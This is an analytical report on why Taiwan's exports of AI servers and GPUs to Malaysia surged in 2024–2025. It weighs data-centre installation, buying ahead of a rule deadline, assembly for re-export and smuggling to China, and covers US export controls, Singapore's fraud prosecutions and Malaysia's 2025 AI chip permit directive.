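# The surge in Taiwan's exports of AI servers and GPUs to Malaysia, 2024–2025

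## Johor's data centres, server assembly and US chip rules before the surge

In 2024 and early 2025, Taiwan's customs data showed Malaysia rising from a minor buyer of AI servers to one of the largest. An AI server is a computer built around several graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly made by Nvidia, which companies use to train and run large AI models. Some of the servers went to data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, but politicians and officials in Washington suspected that others were sent on to China in breach of US export controls. The two accounts are hard to separate because there is some evidence for both. Seer and Tseng, in *Courting the “compute neutrals”*, describe Malaysia as both a logistics hub for illicit chip shipments and a place where Chinese firms lawfully invest in data centres.

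### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the GPUs but owns no chip factory, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Other firms, mostly Taiwanese, mount the GPUs on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. A server typically holds eight GPUs, and a rack-sized system holds up to 72. A buyer abroad, usually a cloud company or a data-centre operator, then installs the servers in a hall with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

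A handful of large firms dominate server building. The annual filing of US server maker Supermicro, *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), lists the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn among its principal competitors. Wistron, which holds about a third of Wiwynn's shares, is another large server builder. When it opened a server plant in Zhubei, Taiwan, in 2025, Nvidia booked the plant's entire capacity through 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

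Wistron, Wiwynn and Supermicro also have factories in Malaysia, so GPU boards shipped there from Taiwan may be going to a data centre or to another factory.

### Why Johor grew

Johor's data centre boom began after neighbouring Singapore, Southeast Asia's digital hub, imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2019, when existing ones were consuming 7% of its electricity and a great deal of water. Investors went to Johor, where land was cheap and power abundant.

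Singapore ended the moratorium in January 2022, which might have ended the overflow, but ChatGPT came out later that year and demand for AI computing set off a second, larger wave of investment (Chandler, 2025, *Malaysia aspires to provide the backbone of the global AI boom*). A training run works through a fixed dataset for days or weeks with no user waiting for a reply, so delays between user and server matter far less than in stock trading or online gaming, and developers can train models wherever land and power are cheapest. Alex Liew, chairman of the Malaysian technology trade association PIKOM, put the running costs of a Malaysian data centre at 30% below Singapore's in The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025). In 2023, Malaysia's main electricity utility launched a scheme to cut the wait for a grid connection from more than three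 years to 12 months.

The industry measures data centres by the power they can supply to computers, in megawatts (MW). The most quoted figure for Johor, from the London market-research firm DC Byte, has the state growing from 10 MW at the start of 2021 to over 1,500 MW in 2024. According to w.media's *Johor* (2024), the figure includes sites under construction, committed projects and projects in early planning. Chandler repeats it without that qualification, so a reader could easily mistake it for working capacity.

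Knight Frank's *Malaysia Data Centre Research Report 2023* (2023) counted 86 MW in operation in Malaysia for 2023. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) put Johor's total at nearly 1,600 MW at the end of 2023, most of it not yet built. DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) gave full figures for both Johor and Singapore in January 2025.

| Date | Place | Operating (MW) | Under construction | Committed | Early stage | Total | Source |
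|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Malaysia | 86 | 37 | 78 | 10 | 211 | Knight Frank |
| End of 2023 | Johor | – | – | – | – | nearly 1,600 | DC Byte |
| January 2025 | Johor | 397 | 206 | 876 | 2,302 | 3,782 | DC Byte |
| January 2025 | Singapore | 1,072 | 22 | 335 | 88 | 1,517 | DC Byte |

"Committed" mostly means that a developer has secured what the project needs, such as land, power and approvals, but has not started building. "Early stage" means that the project still lacks something it needs. Knight Frank's total for the country is a fraction of DC Byte's for Johor alone, so the two firms evidently start counting a project at different points, and their rows do not form one series.

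Only about a tenth of Johor's 3,782 MW of data centre capacity was running in January 2025, and contractors were fitting out another 206 MW. Servers that arrived in the following months could go into the halls being fitted out or into spare room in the working ones. The other 3,200 MW or so was either planned or in empty shells. Operating capacity was also well below planned capacity nationally. In December 2024, 38 Malaysian projects held electricity supply agreements for up to 5,900 MW, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*. A year later, the property firm JLL put the country's operating capacity at about 1,025 MW, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026).

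The research group Epoch AI estimates that two Johor buildings run by the operator DayOne, with 50 MW between them, had computing power equal to 34,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs at the end of 2024. At that density, the 206 MW of halls under construction could have held the equivalent of about 140,000 H100s. This is an upper bound, because cloud companies also use such halls for ordinary storage and web services.

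At the end of 2023, Bridge Data Centres ran 69% of Johor's working data centre capacity. China's GDS, whose international arm later became DayOne, had 23%, and Singapore's Keppel had 4%. More operators soon entered the market. AirTrunk opened a data centre of more than 150 MW in July 2024, TechNode Global reported, and Singapore's Princeton Digital Group opened the first phase of a 150 MW campus the same year. By January 2025, DC Byte counted around 26 operators, some still at the planning stage. It named two tenants, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and Sea, a Singaporean internet company. Microsoft had bought three plots of land.

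### Chinese customers and rented computing power

ByteDance could use chips in Johor without owning them. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, an arrangement known as remote access. The data usually travels over a network, but Seer and Tseng cite a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who carried some 4.8 petabytes of training data into Malaysia on solid-state drives, rented Nvidia-powered servers there to train a model, and went home. Companies can then run the finished model inside China on domestic chips such as Huawei's, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026).

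This was generally lawful. US controls depended on where the chips went and which company received them, and a customer logging in from Beijing did not move any chips. Malaysia required no licence to import AI chips, and its Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls exports of sensitive goods, did not cover Nvidia-powered servers. Operators could in principle rent to almost any client, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). The practice has since grown. The 2026 deal in the Online Citizen's headline gives ByteDance access to 36,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs through a cloud operator in Malaysia, and Nvidia told reporters that it complied with US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

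The share of Malaysia's data-centre capacity that serves Chinese customers is uncertain. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that people in the industry put it at about half of 1.4 gigawatts. That is a guess from November 2026, and the share two years earlier may have been quite different. Outsiders have no good way to check the estimate, since Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. Nvidia requires its own cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, which is compatible with the estimate. If the share was near half, Chinese demand could account for a large volume of imports without any GPU leaving Malaysia.

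### The server plants

Some GPUs sent to Johor were bound to leave again lawfully, because companies also build servers there. In October 2023 Wiwynn opened a plant at Senai Airport City to assemble servers into complete racks for large data centres (Wiwynn 2023). It intended the site from the outset to be a manufacturing centre for the whole Asia-Pacific region. It also planned a second plant there to make the circuit boards, and its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) dates mass production of motherboards in Malaysia to the last quarter of 2024, close to the start of the surge.

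Supermicro's Johor plant began operating at about the same time. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* cites a Taiwanese newspaper report that the plant began shipping by the end of 2024. In mid-2025, Supermicro was still describing its Malaysian production as ramping up. TrendForce's article also gives the Johor site's capacity as up to 5,000 racks a month. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Supermicro (2023) gave that figure as its worldwide capacity, across the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia.

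Server assembly plants import parts and export finished machines, so they raise both a country's imports of GPU boards and its exports of servers. On a customs form, a lawful export from such a plant can look much like the first leg of a smuggling route. The plants' share of the trade is hard to estimate. Wiwynn also builds servers around ordinary processors and custom AI chips, so a busy factory in Johor does not necessarily mean a large flow of Nvidia GPUs.

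### US chip rules up to May 2025

The United States can control a chip made in Taiwan and sold to Malaysia because its export rules cover certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first used this power on AI chips in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted sales of advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, but shipments to Malaysia needed no licence.

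A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to three groups of countries that raised concerns about national security or missile technology or were under a US arms embargo. The list included Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia was not on it, according to the country list in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

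For Malaysia, the new part of the rule was that an exporter needed a licence if it knew the chips were for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad to train models they could not train at home.

A Malaysian company could buy GPUs for its own data centre without a US licence, but a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance needed one. Sending the GPUs on from Malaysia to China also required a licence, which BIS would refuse by default. However, the Malaysian company could let ByteDance use the GPUs while they stayed in Malaysia. BIS knew of this gap but had only asked for public comments on whether to regulate cloud rental. The headquarters test also depended on what the exporter knew, which gave a dishonest buyer a reason to hide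 who owned it.

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration greatly expanded its export controls with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. Eighteen allies, including Taiwan, were exempt. Malaysia was in the large middle group of countries, each capped at 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, for 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the cap at about 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, or 100,000 if the country's government signed a security agreement with Washington.

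At the density Epoch AI estimated for DayOne's buildings, 50,000 H100s would fill roughly 74 MW, well under half of what Johor had under construction that month. The cap had several ways around it, however:

- Orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count, though this route was closed to sales through distributors.
- Companies from the United States or the 18 allies could apply for trusted status and place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in a country such as Malaysia.
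- Companies from most other countries, Malaysia included but China excluded, could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.
- Factories could import chips in order to build servers, provided that neither they nor their parent companies had their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule would have hit hardest a mid-sized operator in Johor that bought thousands of GPUs and had no trusted status.

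Exporters did not have to comply with the AI diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. The US Bureau of Industry and Security intended to count shipments against each country's allowance from 1 January, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so early deliveries would on paper have used up Malaysia's share. Companies still had a good reason to hurry, because they needed no licence for chips delivered before 15 May.

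The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced on 13 May, two days before the deadline, that the Trump administration was rescinding the rule and had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. It also included guidance on protecting supply chains against diversion, meaning the delivery of controlled goods to prohibited users or countries, and a warning about the consequences of letting US chips train or run Chinese AI models. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted that the formal notice and a replacement rule were still to come. Malaysia therefore never came under an enforced cap. Exporters kept applying the October 2023 test, and the US licence rule of November 2026 came eighteen months later.

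## The surge in Taiwan's customs figures and how to read it

An anonymous X user, kakashiii111, was among the first to notice how much computing hardware Taiwan was sending to Malaysia. Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips and policy, credited the account when he posted about the rise on 15 April 2025, a month before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance deadline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Heim offered two possible explanations, a rush to beat the deadline or processing in Malaysia before the goods moved on. Press coverage soon focused on a third possibility, that the hardware was being smuggled to China.

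When the April figures came out, kakashiii111 posted a longer series, which Nenni (2025) reproduced in *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*. In that series, Taiwan's exports of GPUs to Malaysia were $817 million in 2022, $1.28 billion in 2023 and $4.88 billion in 2024. In 2025 they were $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February, $1.96 billion in March and $2.74 billion in April. The four-month total of $6.45 billion was a third more than in all of 2024.

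In 2023 Malaysia was not among Taiwan's five largest markets for computers, which were the United States, the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Thailand and Germany, according to the trade-data site OEC. By the first quarter of 2025 it ranked second for information, communication and audio-visual products, a broader category in which computers made up about 72% of exports. *2025年1-3月臺灣出口情勢分析* (2025), a Taiwanese slide deck based on government data, gives Malaysia 8.5% of these exports, far behind the United States (50.2%) and just ahead of Mexico (8.0%). Malaysia would rank third if mainland China and Hong Kong were counted as one market.

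### What the "GPU" figures count

Customs authorities classify goods by HS code, an international numbering system in which four digits give a broad heading and six a narrower subheading. These are the codes that matter here:

- **8471** covers computers and their units, from cheap laptops to AI servers.
- **8471.50** is the subheading for processing units, where Nvidia puts its complete AI systems.
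- **8471.80** is a residual subheading for other computer units. Heim thought exports under this code followed a pattern consistent with AI chips.
- **8473** covers parts for office machines, including computers. Nvidia classifies graphics cards and AI accelerators under 8473.30, the subheading for computer parts.

GPUs have no customs code of their own, and similar boards may be declared under 8471.80 or 8473.30, depending on how the exporter describes them. Tom's Hardware could get totals from Taiwan's trade authority only at the four-digit code level, which combines AI servers with notebook computers.

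The "GPU" series posted on X cannot be for GPUs alone. Its figure for Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in March 2025 is $1.96 billion, slightly more than the combined value of all goods exported under headings 8471 ($1.874 billion) and 8473 ($61 million) that month. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* (2025) printed both the $1.96 billion and the $1.87 billion figures without noting the conflict.

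kakashiii111 most likely used the total for the whole information, communication and audio-visual category, which also includes routers and storage media. Taiwan exported $43.5 billion of these goods in the first quarter, and Malaysia's 8.5% share comes to $3.70 billion. The X figures for January to March add up to $3.71 billion.

A broader category would also explain why the 2023 baselines disagree. Tom's Hardware gives $3.4 million for heading 8471 in March 2023, while the X post shows March 2025 up 3,400% on 2023, which implies a base of about $56 million. The X series totals $1.28 billion for the whole of 2023. But according to OEC, Malaysia's third-largest supplier of computers that year, Vietnam, sold it only $181 million, so Taiwan must have sold it less. Much of the early X series evidently covered goods other than computers.

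This matters less for 2025, because servers dominated by then. According to the Taiwanese slides, sales of servers to Malaysia grew more than those of any other product in the first quarter, rising 816.8% from a year earlier, so laptops cannot explain the surge. The series is a fair guide to the growth in server shipments in 2025, but it overstates the value of the GPUs and is a poor guide to earlier years.

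### Misleading percentages

Some of the percentages in the press made the rise look more unusual than it was. March exports under heading 8471 were up 366% on March 2024 and 55,117% on March 2023. Both numbers are correct, but Taiwan sold Malaysia so few computers in March 2023 that one modest order would have multiplied the total. The 3,400% in the Tom's Hardware headline also compares with 2023, although the headline places the whole rise in 2025.

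Even a one-year comparison can mislead. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.401 billion for computer exports in March, up 1,389.7% from $161 million a year earlier. Neither amount matches Tom's Hardware's figures for March, and both are probably for April. If so, exports rose by 28% between March and April, but the annual growth rate almost quadrupled because April 2024 had been a weak month.

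The comparison with Nvidia's revenue has a different flaw. kakashiii111 divided the $5.33 billion exported from February to April by the $43 billion Nvidia had forecast for roughly the same quarter, and concluded that Malaysia accounted for around 13% of Nvidia's sales. But the customs value of a server includes memory, ordinary processors, a chassis and the assembler's margin, and much of that money never reaches Nvidia. The estimate can't be corrected using Nvidia's accounts, because the company reports sales by the customer's billing address rather than where the hardware goes.

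### After April 2025

The X series stops in April. For later months, the best substitute is Taiwan's exports of all goods to Malaysia. The Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics April 2025* (2025) and related bulletins take these figures from the trade authority's database. The January figure below is the first-quarter total, calculated from the growth reported in the Taiwanese slides, minus the February and March figures.

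| Month | All goods ($ billion) | X series ($ billion) | Source for all goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 2.49 | 1.12 | *2025年1-3月臺灣出口情勢分析* |
| February 2025 | 2.13 | 0.63 | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| March 2025 | 3.60 | 1.96 | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| April 2025 | 4.24 | 2.74 | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| May 2025 | 2.61 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| June 2025 | 2.51 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
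| August 2025 | 3.74 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| September 2025 | 3.05 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| October 2025 | 3.51 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| November 2025 | 2.88 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| December 2025 | 2.50 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| February 2026 | 2.62 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
| March 2026 | 3.84 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |
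| April 2026 | 3.83 | – | Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center |

Subtracting the X series from the total leaves between $1.4 billion and $1.6 billion in each of the first four months, mostly semiconductors and other components. This remainder barely moved, so the swings in the total came mainly from computer hardware. If the remainder stayed near $1.5 billion, hardware exports fell to about $1.1 billion in May and $1 billion in June, then recovered to about $2.2 billion in August. The same assumption gives about $2.3 billion for both March and April 2026, which is probably too high because Taiwan's component exports were also growing.

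July 2025 was probably a strong month too. Taiwan's exports to Southeast Asia as a whole rose 71.6% that month (Liu, 2025, *Taiwan Export Growth Hits Highest Since 2010*), the fastest growth of any month from February to December. Over the full year, exports to Malaysia grew 89.6%, compared with 178% for Mexico and 78% for the United States, according to ING's *Taiwan’s 2025 trade surplus nearly doubles amid AI-driven demand* (2026). Exports to Malaysia therefore grew fast, but not out of line with exports to other countries in the server trade.

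By spring 2026 the growth had stopped. April's exports to Malaysia were 10% lower than a year earlier, while exports to Singapore had doubled to $6.1 billion. Taiwan's exports to the world rose 47.1% in the first half of 2026, according to Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Export Record Ripples Through Malaysia’s Tech Sector* (2026).

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The surge has four plausible explanations, which could all be true of different shipments:

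- **Installation in Malaysia.** Operators put the servers into Johor's new data centres. Imports of complete servers should keep coming as halls open, with no matching rise in computer exports.
- **Buying ahead of 15 May.** Customers brought orders forward to avoid the AI Diffusion Rule. Shipments should peak just before the deadline and then drop, perhaps below their earlier level while buyers use up stock.
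- **Assembly for lawful re-export.** Malaysian plants turned boards and servers into finished systems. Computer exports should rise with imports, chiefly to the United States and other places where cloud companies build.
- **Diversion to China.** Imports should exceed what Malaysian data centres and lawful exporters can absorb. The onward shipments may appear in the statistics under a false description or destination, or nowhere.

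The deadline fits the April peak well, since exports fell by 38% in May and stayed low in June. But buying early only moves purchases from one month to another, so the rule can't explain why exports still averaged $3.1 billion a month from August to December, about twice the level of early 2024. The rule can explain some of the peak, but US tariffs were also pushing buyers of many Taiwanese goods to order early that spring.

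### Malaysian imports

Malaysia's import data show the same surge. Imports from Taiwan doubled in April 2025 from a year earlier, to 13.6 billion ringgit, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin April 2025* (2025). Imports for January to May rose 40.3%, according to The Star's *Malaysia-Taiwan trade surges 36.8% to RM92.77bil in first five months of 2025* (2025).

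Malaysia's imports of capital goods, a category of machinery and equipment that includes servers, jumped from 13.0 billion ringgit in March to 23.6 billion in April. They were still 22.7 billion in May, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025), but had fallen to 15.7 billion by August, according to its *Malaysia External Trade Statistics August 2025* (2025).

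Imports of parts for capital goods, which would include GPU boards if importers declared them as parts, grew by only 11.2% in the year to April. Most of the extra equipment therefore seems to have arrived as complete machines or units. This is more consistent with installation than with building servers from loose boards, but it is also compatible with plants such as Wiwynn's, which can fit finished servers into racks and send them on.

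Taiwan may not have been the main source of April's jump. Between March and April, Malaysia's imports from the United States rose by 10.1 billion ringgit, nearly as much as its imports of capital goods did, while its imports from Taiwan rose by only 2.5 billion. But Malaysia records imports by country of origin, so some hardware shipped from Taiwan may count as American.

This may be partly why the two countries' figures do not match. Taiwan recorded $4.24 billion of exports to Malaysia in April, but Malaysia recorded only about $3.1 billion of imports from Taiwan (converted at 4.4 ringgit to the dollar). Shipping time probably explains some of the gap, because in May Malaysia recorded slightly more than Taiwan did. Goods that only change ships in a Malaysian port may also be missing from the import figures. Transshipment would produce this kind of mismatch, but the mismatch has too many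 innocent causes to count as evidence of smuggling.

### Malaysian exports

The best evidence for assembly is the growth in Malaysia's own computer exports. In 2023 Malaysia exported $5.16 billion of computers and imported $3.35 billion, according to OEC. *Malàisia*, a country profile by the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ, gives computers as 4.2% of Malaysia's exports and 5.4% of its imports in 2025. Applying those shares to the annual totals implied by the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) gives roughly $16 billion of computer exports and $18 billion of computer imports, at 4.3 ringgit to the dollar.

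On that rough estimate, Malaysia's computer imports grew by about $15 billion in two years and its computer exports by $10–11 billion, so growth in exports matched much of the growth in imports. The difference does not measure what stayed in Malaysia, because exported servers also contain chips imported under other codes, and both totals include laptops.

The destinations of Malaysia's exports also fit a lawful server trade. Its exports of electrical and electronic products to the United States rose 63.7% in the year to April 2025 and 73.2% in the year to December. Its total exports to Mexico, where Taiwanese firms also assemble servers, rose from 1.7 billion ringgit in April 2024 to 4.1 billion a year later. Electronics were still driving growth in trade with Mexico in July, according to *Malaysia External Trade Statistics July 2025* (2025) from MATRADE, Malaysia's export promotion agency.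 Taiwan's finance ministry similarly credited companies moving their supply chains out of China, along with new AI business, for Taiwan's record sales to Malaysia and several neighbours in the first half of 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

Re-exports, meaning goods that leave in much the same state as they arrived, rose 46% in the year to April, an increase of 10.6 billion ringgit. Imports that Malaysia retained rose by a similar amount, 10.9 billion ringgit. The two increases don't show how much of the new hardware stayed in Malaysia and how much left, because the figures cover every kind of product. Statisticians also calculate retained imports by subtracting one month's re-exports from the same month's imports, without following particular goods.

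### Signs of diversion

Malaysia's recorded exports to China grew by only 2.1% in the year to April, and those to Hong Kong fell by 1.9%. This is weak evidence against diversion, since a smuggler is unlikely to declare a banned AI server's true destination to customs. The hardware could also go through a third country first. Exports of electrical and electronic products to Singapore rose 35.5% in the same period, but much ordinary trade takes that route.

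The timing is also consistent with both smuggling and lawful use. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia began to rise sharply in December 2023, just after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. The tighter controls gave smugglers more to gain, but they also gave Chinese companies more reason to rent computing power lawfully in Malaysia.

The spring of 2025 offers a somewhat better test of whether diversion was driving Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. In April the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which made smuggling more profitable. Dealers moved over $1 billion of banned chips into China between April and July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). If diversion was driving the exports, they would probably have stayed high in May and June. They fell, although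 dealers may have been selling hardware that had reached Malaysia in March or April.

### Would the GPUs have fitted into Malaysia's data centres?

A rough estimate of the number of GPUs exported helps in assessing whether installation was physically possible. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose imports later drew scrutiny, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to press reporting quoted by Epoch AI. That is about $34,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server. At this price, the $6.45 billion of exports from January to April 2025 would amount to about 190,000 GPUs.

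Epoch AI estimated a density of about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU for DayOne's Johor buildings. At that density, the 190,000 GPUs would need about 280 MW, more than the 206 MW being fitted out in Johor in January 2025 but less than half of the 603 MW running or under construction.

Adding the $4.88 billion from 2024 brings the total to about 335,000 GPUs needing about 490 MW, or four-fifths of the combined capacity. Ordinary cloud services also used those halls, so capacity would have been tight in early 2025 but less so as more halls opened.

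The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the exports were not GPU servers, so 190,000 is probably too many. But Megaspeed's purchases included many of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, which draw more power than an H100, and Malaysia also received hardware from countries other than Taiwan.

Data center capacity limits how many GPUs Malaysia could have housed, but even if shipments matched it, that would not prove the servers were installed there. Operators could have filled the space with ordinary cloud equipment or servers from elsewhere, or left it empty, while the Taiwanese hardware moved on. A shortage of space would not prove smuggling either, since importers can keep servers in warehouses and factories can lawfully export them. Finding out where the servers went would require tracing them individually, which trade statistics do not allow.

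## US pressure and Malaysia's permit requirement, 2025

Police in Singapore were trying to trace some individual servers before the surge peaked. In February 2025, after an anonymous tip-off, the police and Singapore Customs began investigating several companies that had bought servers and exported them to Malaysia. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud over purchases worth about $390 million.

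### The Singapore prosecutions

Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. The third, Li Ming, a Chinese national, was the controller of a firm called Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's executives told the suppliers Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

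The charges are for fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Lying about the end user matters under US rules because whether a supplier needed a licence depended on what it knew about the buyer. But a court could convict all three men without establishing where the servers went. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that he did not know whether they had stayed there.

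In November 2026, Singapore police were still investigating whether someone had rerouted servers bound for Malaysia to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, and had announced no finding. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) said the servers had passed through Singapore without entering the local market. Police needed records from abroad, but the ministry complained that Supermicro had given limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI had produced little. The investigation also covers Megaspeed, the cloud company whose purchases gave the price per GPU used above, but police had not charged it.

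Prosecutors expanded the original case in 2026, charging Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April and four companies, three of them in the Aperia Group, in July. Police seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. On 13 November 2026, a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Shi held senior posts at two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, which allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

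The November charges therefore concern the next step in the same chain, the declared end user's resale of servers. If the 917 servers held eight GPUs each, they would be worth roughly $250 million at Megaspeed's average price, nearly two-thirds of the $390 million in the original case. Police have not said how many servers are involved in both cases.

The $390 million equals about 8% of the value of hardware shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia in 2024, according to the X series. The series may not include these servers, though, because Taiwan's customs would probably have recorded a server sold to a Singapore company as an export to Singapore, and some may have come from factories outside Taiwan. The case is evidence that buyers misled suppliers about servers bound for Malaysia, but it cannot explain the surge in direct shipments.

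### Washington's requests

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Washington wanted to ensure that servers reached their intended data centres and did not leave on another ship. Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, to tighten regulation of data centres.

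Malaysia had few legal tools for monitoring AI chip imports. It did not license them, so the government had no list of approved buyers to check deliveries against. Malaysian police began investigating the US allegations as early as April 2025, according to AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026), but the public learned of this only in November 2026. The home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, then declined to say whether police had found any evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

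In June the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each, carrying 80 terabytes of training data in total. Seer and Tseng give the figure as 4.8 petabytes, which is exactly 60 times as much, so someone probably read the 80 terabytes as the capacity of each of the 60 drives. The engineers' employer rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre to train its model.

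MITI, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, and noted that the Strategic Trade Act did not control such servers. It does not seem to have announced a breach since, and it is hard to identify one from the published facts. Smuggling means moving controlled goods to a forbidden place or user, but here the chips stayed in Malaysia while the engineers brought in data and took home a trained model. US rules did not generally require a licence to rent out computing power either. The episode showed American officials that a server could be at its declared location and still serve a Chinese developer, which monitoring shipments would not prevent.

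Early in July, Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, in order to stop smuggling through the two countries. Under the draft, companies based in the United States and some friendly countries could have kept shipping without a licence for a few months. The department did not issue the rule in 2025. The draft was awkward for Malaysia, which was negotiating with Washington over tariffs at the time.

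Malaysia introduced its permit requirement on 14 July. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) linked it to the reported US draft, and the timing makes some connection likely. However, work on the requirement may have started earlier, since Zafrul's task force had been in place since March.

### The chips that the directive covers

The control is an eight-paragraph order with a technical annex attached, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). Most of its substance is in the annex, which defines an "advanced AI chip" by two measures:

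- **Total processing performance** is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.
- **Performance density** is that score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern three-dimensional transistors.

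The directive covers a chip with any of these combinations:

| Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

Chips scoring below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres, an exemption that covers most gaming cards. The control also applies to computers and circuit boards that contain a covered chip, such as AI servers and GPU boards.

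Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, notes that the definition of the chips mirrors the one in the US export rules. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, far above the threshold. Nvidia's weaker H20 scores about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, so it falls just outside the definition. The US restricted the H20 in April, but Malaysia's directive did not adopt that restriction.

### Notice, permit and penalties

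Section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 is a catch-all provision for goods that are not on the Act's Strategic Items List but could still contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Act's main permit system covers the listed goods, such as military and nuclear equipment. Anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that an unlisted item is meant for a "restricted activity" must notify MITI at least 30 days before exporting it, transshipping it or bringing it through Malaysia in transit. A restricted activity is one that supports weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or a transaction with someone engaged in such work.

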